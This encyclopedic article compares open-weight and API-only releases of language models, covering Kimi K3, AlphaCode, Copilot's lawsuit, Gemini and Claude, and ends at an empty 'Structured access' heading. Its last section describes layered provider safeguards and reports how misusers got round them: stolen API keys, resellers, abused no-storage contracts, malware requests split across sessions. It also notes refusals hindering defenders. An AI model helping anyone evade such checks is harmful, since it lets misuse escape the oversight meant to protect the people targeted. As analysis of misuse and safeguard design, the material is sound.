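# Open-weight and API-only release of frontier language models: safety and access

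## What model weights are, and the forms a release can take

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company can release one in two main ways. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. In an API-only release, it keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells use of the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private.

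How a model is released matters most for frontier models, whose abilities match or approach the best at the time. Publishing the weights lets researchers and firms study, adapt and run such a model without asking the developer. It also lets people with harmful aims do the same, and the developer cannot recall weights that others have copied. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and for which models.

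### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The program converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

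No engineer chooses the weights. They begin as random values, and training corrects them on a vast store of text. At each position in a text the training program checks what probability p the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes an error, L = −log p. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69; at 0.01 the error is 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight w, how L would change if w were a little larger, and shifts w in the direction that lowers the error:

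w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The small number η sets the size of the step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this first stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, takes less computing power. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage, and that behaviour is stored in the weights too.

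Running the finished model on an input is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It requires the weights, code that carries out the multiplications in the right order, and enough fast memory to hold everything. For the largest models, memory is the obstacle. The model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a release) of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, or 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Willison (2026). A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of it. K3 splits most of its weights into blocks, or "experts", and selects 16 of 896 for each token, so only 104 billion weights enter each calculation. This reduces computation but saves little storage, since the next token may need different blocks. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight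 model from August 2025 with about 20 billion weights, needs about 10 gigabytes by the same calculation, so it fits in the memory of a good home computer.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a new and much smaller set of examples, such as legal drafts or text in a language that the developer neglected. In its simplest form, it changes the numbers in the model file but not the file's structure. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with state-of-the-art models. Fine-tuning works for any content, so anyone who holds the weights can also use it to remove the model's refusals.

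### What passes through an API

A user of a hosted model never receives the weights. In the sample code on K3's model card, the user's program sends a structured text to the provider over the internet. The text names the model, limits the length of the reply (to 4,096 tokens in the sample), sets a level of reasoning effort, and contains the conversation so far. The provider's servers run the model on this text and return the answer along with the model's written reasoning. Moonshot AI describes the format of this exchange as compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

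In the sample conversation, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and answers with the first three. The user then asks for the other two. The programmer has to send the earlier reasoning back with the new question, because those two numbers appear nowhere else in the request and the first exchange did not change the weights. The provider therefore receives the full text of every request and can store or filter it. A chat app works in much the same way, except that the provider's own software composes the requests.

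A developer can publish a model's weights and also sell access to it through an API. Moonshot AI offered K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026, published the weights on 27 July, and went on selling API access. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. If a model is API-only, other companies need the developer's agreement to offer a rival service on the same weights.

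### The parts of a system and the scale of release

A developer can decide separately about each of these:

- the weights;
- the inference code, which runs the model;
- the training code, including its settings and the programs that cleaned and filtered the data;
- the training data, or failing that a description of its contents and origin;
- the documentation, e.g. test results, known risks and an account of the training method;
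- the licence, i.e. the terms on which others may use the rest.

Developers withhold different parts of a system for different reasons. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists privacy, consent and intellectual property as reasons to withhold data and documentation, and competition and misuse as reasons to withhold training code. Outsiders can sometimes work out what a developer has withheld. For example, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, and outsiders determined the sizes of the models behind it by running test software on the API.

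Solaiman arranges releases on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale that separates plain API access from fine-tuning through the API. The two scales combined give the following steps.

| Step | What leaves the developer | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only (DeepMind's Gopher, when announced) | At most an announcement and selected samples | Read about the model |
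| Hosted app (Midjourney, an image generator) | Outputs, through the provider's own interface | Enter requests and look at the results |
| API (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Outputs, sent to the user's software | Build the model into products and test it at scale |
| API with fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Outputs of a version adapted to the user | Have the provider train that version on the user's examples; its weights stay with the provider |
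| Gated download | Weights, to approved applicants | Run, inspect and alter the model on their own hardware |
| Open weights (Kimi K3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4) | Weights, to anyone | The same without approval, and pass on copies or altered versions as far as the licence allows |
| Full publication (OLMo) | Weights, code and data, to anyone | Also trace behaviour back to the data, and train the model again from the start |

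Solaiman also counts staged release, the widening of access in steps, as a separate level, though it is a way of moving between levels. Gated downloads are hard to control because researchers share files within their circles, where the developer cannot monitor them. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened a hosted version.

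A developer that only hosts its model can update filters, close accounts or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the critical boundary between forms of release at the point where the weights become public, because the developer then loses all of these powers. It loses them whether or not it also releases the training data.

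What a developer releases also differs from what people can use. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two and proposes judging access by resourcing, usability and utility, as well as by whether a component is available. Anyone may download K3, for example, but hardly anyone owns a machine that could run it. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* reports the New York Times' judgement that most users will go through Moonshot's subscription service or a company licensed by Moonshot, so in practice they will be using a hosted model, though with a choice of hosts.

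### Open-weight and open-source

The Herald Business headline calls K3 "open-source", a term newspapers and companies often use for any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test in 2024 with version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition*. The terms of an open-source AI system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. So that people can modify it properly, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, but must describe that data in detail.

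K3 fails this test. Moonshot AI published the weights and a 47-page technical report, but not the complete training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2, passed when volunteers tried the definition out on existing systems. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or came under incompatible terms. The FAQ cautions that these results are not certifications. Apertus, a more recent model that a Swiss consortium released with its data and code in September 2025, also meets the definition.

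Critics call it "openwashing" when a company presents an open-weight model as open-source. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that such models benefit from open source's reputation but offer few of its advantages. Users can run them and train them further, but according to Marcus the models are neither transparent nor fully customisable. A commenter in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, compares Llama with the database program PostgreSQL. The commenter says they could immediately rebuild PostgreSQL from its source code if every working copy disappeared, but that nobody could restore Llama's weights after a similar loss without the data and the training code.

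The usual reply is that most users need only the weights, and there is a good deal of truth in it. The same commenter concedes that most people would never look at the data or the code, and that few could afford to retrain a frontier model even with both. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour starts from the trained weights, and the Open Source Initiative grants that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the training data. Its article on open weights nevertheless dismisses what weights alone permit as "superficial fine-tuning". That is probably too harsh, since Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains in ability to post-training, which is work on an existing model. The reply is much weaker for people who want to study a model. A researcher needs the data, or at least a full account of it, to find out where a bias came from or whether a benchmark's questions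 were in the training text.

Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, criticizes the Initiative's definition from the other side. He regards training data as the true source code of a neural network and finds the definition far too lax because it allows that data to be secret. The meaning of "open-source" in AI is therefore likely to remain contested. "Open-weight" is the safer term, and Willison credits Moonshot AI with using it consistently for K3. It is also more useful in the dispute over safety, because a person needs the weights but not the training data to run a model or strip out its refusals.

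### Conditions on a downloadable model

K3 would not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard even if Moonshot AI published all its data, because the licence requires permission for some uses. The earlier Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 under the standard, very permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence keeps this requirement under the new name and adds a stricter one. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of the model if the company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months.

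The licence, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, defines such a business as one that gives third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. It exempts products that merely have the model built into particular features, and services that only relay requests to another host. A hospital could therefore run K3 on its own servers for its own staff without paying Moonshot AI, while a cloud company that wants to sell K3 by the token has to negotiate. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it.

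These are legal limits. A person who ignores the licence can run the downloaded weights just as well as one who has signed the agreement, so the terms mainly bind companies that Moonshot AI could identify and sue. The legal basis for such a suit is also uncertain, because the Open Source Initiative leaves open whether copyright covers model weights and expects the answer to emerge as the legal system deals with more cases.

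## Four examples: AlphaCode, GitHub Copilot, Gemini and Claude

The public cannot download the weights of AlphaCode, Gemini or Claude, or of the model that GitHub Copilot originally used, so licence terms like Moonshot AI's do not apply to them. The four systems differ in who can use them and in what their developers publish. DeepMind published AlphaCode's method and part of its data but gave the public no way to use it. GitHub offers Copilot to anyone with an account, and Microsoft has published much of the program that runs on the user's computer. Google and Anthropic sell Gemini and Claude through several channels and publish long documents about their tests, but little that would help anyone build such a model. Programmers also have an interest in being able to find out whether a system has copied their code.

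### AlphaCode, a paper and a dataset

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, in February 2022. Contestants typically get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve as many as they can. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests and accepts it only if it passes all of them. One problem from the contest site Codeforces gives two strings of letters. The program must determine whether someone typing the first string could end up with the second by pressing backspace instead of some of the letters. The problem statement includes a few worked examples, and the contestant has to find the method.

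To build AlphaCode, Li, Choi and colleagues first trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of code in twelve programming languages (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). The code came from a snapshot of public GitHub repositories (project folders that anyone can view) dated 14 July 2021. They then fine-tuned the model on CodeContests, their own collection of 13,328 past contest problems with human solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. The labels meant that they could always ask the model for a correct solution at contest time.

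For a new problem the system worked as follows:

1. **Generation.** The model wrote a very large number of programs, up to millions for one problem, half in Python and half in C++. To keep them varied, the system put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in front of the problem text.
2. **Filtering.** The system ran every program on the worked examples in the problem statement and threw out those that gave a wrong answer. This removed about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program survived.
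3. **Clustering.** A second model invented further inputs for the problem. The system ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped the ones whose outputs agreed. It then submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to a limit of ten.

Filtering a million programs would leave about ten thousand, and submitting ten of those at random would waste attempts on programs that do the same thing with different code. Li and colleagues found that it worked best to group programs that behave alike and start with the largest groups. They suggest that correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways. Google DeepMind (2022) presents the procedure as a replacement for the trial and error of human contestants, who also write, test and discard drafts before submitting one.

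The main measure in the paper is n@k, the percentage of problems solved when a system may draw k samples and submit n of them. With n = 10, the best version of AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the CodeContests problems that DeepMind had kept out of training. DeepMind also simulated entry into ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle of the field, and its estimated rank in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. Because Codeforces rewards speed, the estimates also depended on how much time the simulation counted for each answer. The average rank was in the top 48.4% under the most favourable assumption and the top 77.2% under the least favourable. It seems fair to say that AlphaCode was about as good as a typical contestant, a level no program had reached before.

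The AlphaCode paper lists five model sizes, from 284 million to 41.1 billion weights, and gives the number of layers, training steps and tokens for each, as well as learning rates and sampling settings. DeepMind put CodeContests on GitHub for anyone to download and set up a website showing the model's work on sample problems. It did not release the weights, the training code or the 715-gigabyte file collection, and it offered no service. At the end of 2022, *Programming Is Hard* (2022) still described AlphaCode as unavailable "as an API or otherwise".

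CodeContests was the part that outsiders could put to work. Other groups could train and test their own models on it, and they could verify DeepMind's claims about its quality by running programs. Older collections had so few tests per problem that wrong programs often passed. When Li and colleagues inspected 50 accepted solutions by hand for each collection, they found 30% of them wrong in one older set and 60% in another, against 4% in CodeContests. (Many more of the accepted solutions in CodeContests were right but too slow.)

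A laboratory with enough money could also have built something like AlphaCode. It would have known the snapshot date, the languages and the filtering rules, such as dropping files over one megabyte. But it could not have collected the same data, because people constantly change and delete repositories, so its weights would have differed. The contest rank and the 34.2% rested on DeepMind's own reports. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) notes that only DeepMind had evaluated the model until then. The paper compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones for similarity and performance, but could not test the model on new problems without access to it.

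Outsiders face the same obstacle in checking for copying. Li and colleagues report that AlphaCode did not solve problems by reproducing stretches of its training code. To repeat their search, an outsider would need many new programs from the model and the exact GitHub collection used in training. CodeContests would allow only a partial check.

DeepMind's reasons for this mix must partly be inferred. The expense of generating up to millions of programs per answer is probably enough to explain why it offered no public service, but not why it kept the weights private. At two bytes each, the 41.1 billion weights take up about 82 gigabytes, which a university laboratory could have stored and run, though with far fewer samples per problem. The paper discusses the risks and benefits of code generation, and DeepMind also had commercial reasons to keep a leading model to itself.

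### AlphaCode 2 and what Google sells now

Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, in December 2023, together with the first Gemini models. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that kept the sampling, filtering and clustering and added a scoring model to pick the most promising program from each of the ten largest clusters. Its models were all versions of Gemini Pro, and The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind credited the switch to Gemini Pro for the improvement.

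TechCrunch reports that the test covered 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of them, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode, and Google estimated that it would have beaten 85% of the entrants. One competitive programmer thought this estimate was too generous because the system could make ten attempts at each problem, while contests penalise wrong answers. Others suspected that test problems had leaked into the training data. Outsiders could not settle either point because Google released even less than in 2022, publishing only a short report with no new dataset, weights or service. The system's makers said it needed a lot of trial and error and was too costly to operate at scale.

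Both results are now dated. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025). It solved one problem that no university team managed. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could already use a lighter version of the model in the Gemini app, but not the version that had competed. Much like readers of the AlphaCode paper, they could not run the competing model to confirm its result.

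By November 2026 Google was selling Gemini 4 Carbon for programming work on a much larger scale. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* quotes a Google executive as saying that teams inside the company had seen it run for days on a single engineering task, such as finding and fixing a subtle bug in a large codebase. Far more people can use a model like this than could ever use AlphaCode, but they know much less about how its developer made it.

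### Copilot and "open" training data

Many programmers use Gemini and its rivals through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as the user types, answers questions and carries out longer tasks. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores and manages software projects, sells Copilot by subscription and also offers a limited free plan. Copilot's first model was a version of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on code from GitHub. OpenAI has also used the name Codex for a coding agent since 2025. In 2021, OpenAI reported that it had trained the research version of the model on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories. Copilot ran on a separate production version, and OpenAI did not publish the weights of either.

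Because the code came from public projects, people sometimes say that Copilot learned from open data. That can mean several things:

- **Readable by anyone.** The files are on the public internet, and a visitor needs no permission to look at them.
- **Openly licensed.** The authors have given others the right to copy, change and reuse the code, usually on certain conditions.
- **Released as a dataset.** The developer of the model has published the collection it trained on, or an exact list of its contents, so others can search it or train on it themselves.

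Anyone could read the code Copilot was originally trained on, but only part of it was openly licensed. GitHub says it built the initial models from publicly available data and some hand-written code samples. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, notes that much of the code in public repositories is under open-source licences, which commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Other public repositories have no licence. Their owners let people read the code but have not granted a general right to reuse it. Neither GitHub nor OpenAI has released the collected code as a dataset.

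A programmer who wants to know whether Copilot reproduces their work can therefore only experiment, for instance by typing the opening lines of one of their files and seeing what Copilot suggests. A close match is strong evidence that it does, but finding none proves little, since another prompt might have produced one.

### The lawsuit over Copilot

In November 2022, several programmers who had published code on GitHub filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot producing what they called "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the accompanying names, notices and licence terms. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that the district court in California dismissed most of their many claims, which included fraud and interference with contracts, in May 2023. After further rounds, one claim under the Digital Millennium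 Copyright Act (DMCA) and two for breach of contract remained. The district judge then dismissed the DMCA claim too, and the programmers appealed.

The claim rests on section 1202(b) of the Act, which makes it unlawful to remove or alter "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms. The programmers argued that the companies removed this information from the code before training, and also that Copilot removes it whenever it reproduces the code for a user.

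The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, rejected the claim on 16 September 2026. It refused to consider the argument about training. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains that the district court had repeatedly said the case was not about training, and that the programmers' lawyers had failed to correct it. On the argument about output, the judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of seeing their code reproduced, but held that a person can only remove or alter something that is already there. The complaint described Copilot as a model that predicts the most likely continuation of a text. Miller concluded that such a system creates new works, which never contained the authors' information.

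Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) compares the ruling with earlier cases. In one, somebody cropped a printed credit off a photograph before reproducing it, which counts as removal. In another, a photographer shot a mural from an angle that left out the artist's signature, which the court did not consider removal in itself. The judges treated Copilot's output like the mural photograph, but suggested that a search engine displaying a stored file without its notice might be different.

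This distinction matters little to a programmer whose code turns up word for word in someone else's project. The name is missing either way, and language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them exactly. The judges did not require a perfect match, however, and evidence that an output amounts to a copy of an existing work could lead to a different result. They were also concerned about damages. According to National Law Review, the Act allows up to 25,000 dollars per violation, while an ordinary copyright claim is limited to 30,000 dollars per work. If every similar output without a name counted as a violation, few plaintiffs would bother with ordinary copyright law.

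The ruling therefore settles less than some coverage implied. The judges expressly left open whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, and did not decide whether developers may train on licensed code. The two contract claims, which continued in the district court, matter more for the idea of openly licensed data because they concern the conditions in the open-source licences themselves. On 3 December 2026, Khurana & Khurana still counted how contract law applies to AI development among the unresolved questions.

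### What Microsoft has opened, and what GitHub collects

Most people use Copilot inside VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. In June 2025 the VS Code team published the source code of the Copilot Chat extension under the MIT licence. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) gives community innovation and more transparency about data as the main reasons. The release included the system prompts (standing instructions sent to the model), the logic for longer tasks and the code that collects usage statistics (Visual Studio Magazine, 2025). The code for suggestions that appear as a user types and the infrastructure that runs the models remained closed at that point.

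The VS Code team open-sourced the code for Copilot's inline suggestions in November 2025. VS Code's second *Open Source AI Editor* post (2025) describes what the program does at each keystroke. The program first checks whether the user is typing out the previous suggestion, then whether it can reuse a stored suggestion or a request already under way. If not, it gathers context from the current file, other open files and the rest of the project, turns this into a prompt and sends it to a model. It then tidies the model's answer and decides whether to show one line or several.

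Anyone can now read, change and reuse the code for all of this. A company can use it to check which parts of its files the program sends to outside servers. The code does not help anyone run Copilot's models, because the program still sends its prompts to servers that other people control. In the terms of the Open Source Initiative's definition, Microsoft has opened some of the code around the AI system, but not the weights or the training data.

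Those servers no longer run one model family. In November 2026 GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Copilot's higher plans, and in the following days it added new models from OpenAI and Microsoft. The training data behind Copilot therefore depends on which model the user picks. The terms also vary by model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 comes with data retention by default, and business customers can use it only if an administrator switches it on.

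GitHub also trains its own models, and since 24 April 2026 it has used its customers' work for this. According to GitHub's statement, unless users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans opt out, it may train on what they send to Copilot, the suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names and the structure of their projects. The policy excludes customers on the Business and Enterprise plans. heise's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers with free Pro plans are also exempt.

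GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning in storage. But when a user works on private code with Copilot switched on, Copilot sends parts of that code to GitHub, which may train on them unless the user has opted out. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers such as Anthropic. It justifies the change by citing an earlier trial on data from Microsoft employees, after which users accepted suggestions more often in several programming languages.

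Critics could look up the files that the first version of Copilot learned from, but some of this newer data is not open in any of the senses above. Strangers cannot read a user's private code or exchanges with Copilot, the user has not put them under an open licence, and GitHub does not publish them.

### Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic offer their models in nearly the same way. Consumers use Gemini and Claude through apps, with limited free access and paid subscriptions. Developers send requests through an API. Larger customers can also use the models through a cloud platform. Claude is sold through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a competitor that runs Claude on its own machines under contract.

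Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages. It announced the model in October 2026 and first gave access to selected security specialists through its Fairwind Program. Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that the company was still testing safeguards at the time. The following month, Google opened the model to paying API customers and Ultra subscribers. India TV News' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers* describes a security version that remains within the Fairwind Program. "API-only" can therefore cover quite different degrees of access to what is nominally one model.

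Google publishes model cards and, for some generations, longer technical reports. Anthropic publishes system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. These documents give benchmark scores, describe tests for dangerous abilities and list known weaknesses. Both companies also publish usage policies, which ban purposes such as weapons development or the sexual exploitation of children, and frameworks that describe how they intend to handle more dangerous models. Anthropic has gone further by also publishing the standing instructions of its Claude apps and a long "constitution" that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have.

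The companies keep the weights, training code and training data private. They also withhold the kinds of details that DeepMind published about AlphaCode as a matter of course. Google has disclosed that the Gemini 2.5 models split their weights into experts, as Kimi K3 does, but not how many weights they have. The system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, describes the training data in a few lines as a mixture of public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and text generated by Anthropic. Readers cannot tell from this description whether a particular book or repository was included.

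The companies' reasons are partly commercial. Each sells a product the other would like to copy, so their terms of service restrict using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic also gives a safety reason. Since May 2025, it has run its strongest models under stricter security rules meant to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, because it could no longer rule out that such a model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Publishing the weights would make these rules pointless.

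Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims. Anyone who pays for API access can run a benchmark, and firms such as Artificial Analysis do this as a business. On Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, according to Hindustan Times. Outsiders could check less about AlphaCode in 2022. But API access isn't enough to check everything in a model card. When Google announced Carbon's scores on security tests, only Google had run them, and Free Press Journal points out that nobody had published independent results. To repeat such tests, an outsider needs access to the right version, and the public version may refuse the tasks. Only the company and those it gives access can test the weights themselves or search the training data for copied material.

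A company can make different release decisions for different models. Since February 2024 Google has also published Gemma, a family of open-weight models built with the same research and technology as Gemini. Gemma models are much smaller than Gemini models. The largest in the third generation, from March 2025, has 27 billion weights and fits on a single high-end chip. Google does not publish the training data for Gemma either. Anthropic has no comparable family of open-weight models.

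### The four systems beside Kimi K3 and StarCoder

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with undisclosed training data. StarCoder, a code model from May 2023 with 15.5 billion weights, is much more open. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, trained it on The Stack, a collection of GitHub code that BigCode had tried to limit to permissively licensed work. Programmers could check whether the collection contained their code and ask BigCode to remove it. BigCode then published the data, the training code and the weights, along with a search tool for checking whether generated code came from the training set. StarCoder is far less capable than current models, but its developers answered the question about copying more fully than DeepMind, GitHub, Google or Anthropic have.

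| System | Who can use it | Training data | Weights | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode (2022) | Nobody outside DeepMind | CodeContests released; GitHub collection described but withheld | Withheld | The dataset and sample programs, but not the contest result |
| GitHub Copilot | Anyone with an account; some models only on higher plans | Publicly readable code at first, now also user data; not released | Withheld for the original Codex | The editor extension's source code, and the model's outputs |
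| Gemini | App users, API and cloud customers | Described in general terms | Withheld (Google publishes Gemma's) | Outputs of the version on sale |
| Claude | App users, API and cloud customers | Described in general terms | Withheld | Outputs of the version on sale |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone with the hardware, or through a host; large hosts need an agreement | Withheld | Published | Outputs, the weights, and the effect of changing them |
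| StarCoder | Anyone, except for purposes that the licence forbids | Released | Published | All of the above, plus the source of a given output |

Openness in one column is a poor guide to openness in another. DeepMind released an important part of AlphaCode's data but let nobody use the model, whereas Anthropic lets millions of people use Claude but releases none of its training data. Moonshot AI and BigCode both published weights, but only BigCode's users can search the training data. The two licences also restrict different things. Moonshot AI's mostly restricts large companies that would resell K3. StarCoder's lets companies sell what they build with the model but forbids certain purposes, such as writing malware, so even StarCoder does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires permission for any purpose. The Initiative has said that a later version, StarCoder2,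 would probably meet the definition if BigCode changed its legal terms.

The columns are not wholly independent, since anyone who has downloaded StarCoder's weights can use them for a forbidden purpose all the same.

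## What a provider can control when it keeps the weights

The provider of a hosted model sees every request and can step in at several points, whereas BigCode never sees what people do with StarCoder once they have downloaded it. Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to find a flaw in server software and write code that exploits it. The request might come from an engineer testing their own company's server or from a criminal.

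### From the account to the answer

The programmer first needs an account. The provider can ask for an email address, a payment card or proof of identity, and can block connections from countries it does not serve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists such "know your customer" checks among the things a developer can do because its model sits behind an API. The checks deter casual offenders and let the provider link one person's requests. They fail when the person sending the requests is not the account holder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who attacked several organisations over about three weeks with an API key stolen from an earlier victim. It also describes a reseller who passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within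 days.

The programmer accepts a usage policy when opening the account. The policy states the limits for honest users and gives the provider grounds for closing an account, but it does not detect violations by itself.

The request then goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate AI system that sorts harmless requests from suspicious ones. Fable 5's classifiers look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, and for signs of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests. Our programmer would very probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8, whether they were an engineer or a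 criminal, because the text of the request does not show who owns the server. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and Claude's safeguards hindered Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack on its own servers.

If the filter lets the request through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test in which OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways to bypass a login, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% for approved users who work without those filters. Nearly all the refusals on this test therefore came from the weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further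 to be better at security work and to refuse less of it, completed 95.0%. The sample requests that OpenAI published are blunt, so the low figures are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get.

An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. It can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Like the input filter, it cannot detect what the user intends to do with the text.

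Several imperfect layers can together be much stronger than any one of them. If the input filter, the trained refusal and the output filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the figure would be higher, because a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the input filter is more likely than most to get past the other two layers.

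### After the answer

The provider can also keep records of users' exchanges with the model. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 and other models of similar ability for 30 days and says it uses these records only for safety. Without records, a provider can judge each request only as it arrives. Some business customers have contracts for other models under which the provider stores nothing, and Anthropic names abuse of these contracts as one way researchers at state institutions evade its controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned compromise for companies that do not want to hand over their records, in which the records would stay on the customer's systems and Anthropic's automatic monitoring would run there.

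Stored records let the provider examine many requests together, which is the only way to detect some kinds of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users who believed the service was fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that nobody could have recognised the deception from a single exchange. In another case, an Iranian user asked Claude for help with malware. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less reliably after the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions. Reviewing the sessions together can reveal such a pattern, though often only after the user has received most of the pieces.

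When the provider is convinced of misuse, it can close the account. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 398,000 times, and about one appeal in ten succeeded. These figures are for accounts rather than people, and resellers open accounts by the thousand, so the total is a poor guide to how much misuse Anthropic misses.

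Closing an account does not undo the help already given. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system, which ran on a locally installed language model, kept working.

Finally, the provider can correct the model or its filters for everyone at once, or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic added classifiers for explosives and weapons development after finding several weapons projects among its users. One was run by a group in northern Yemen that wrote guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

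### Structured access

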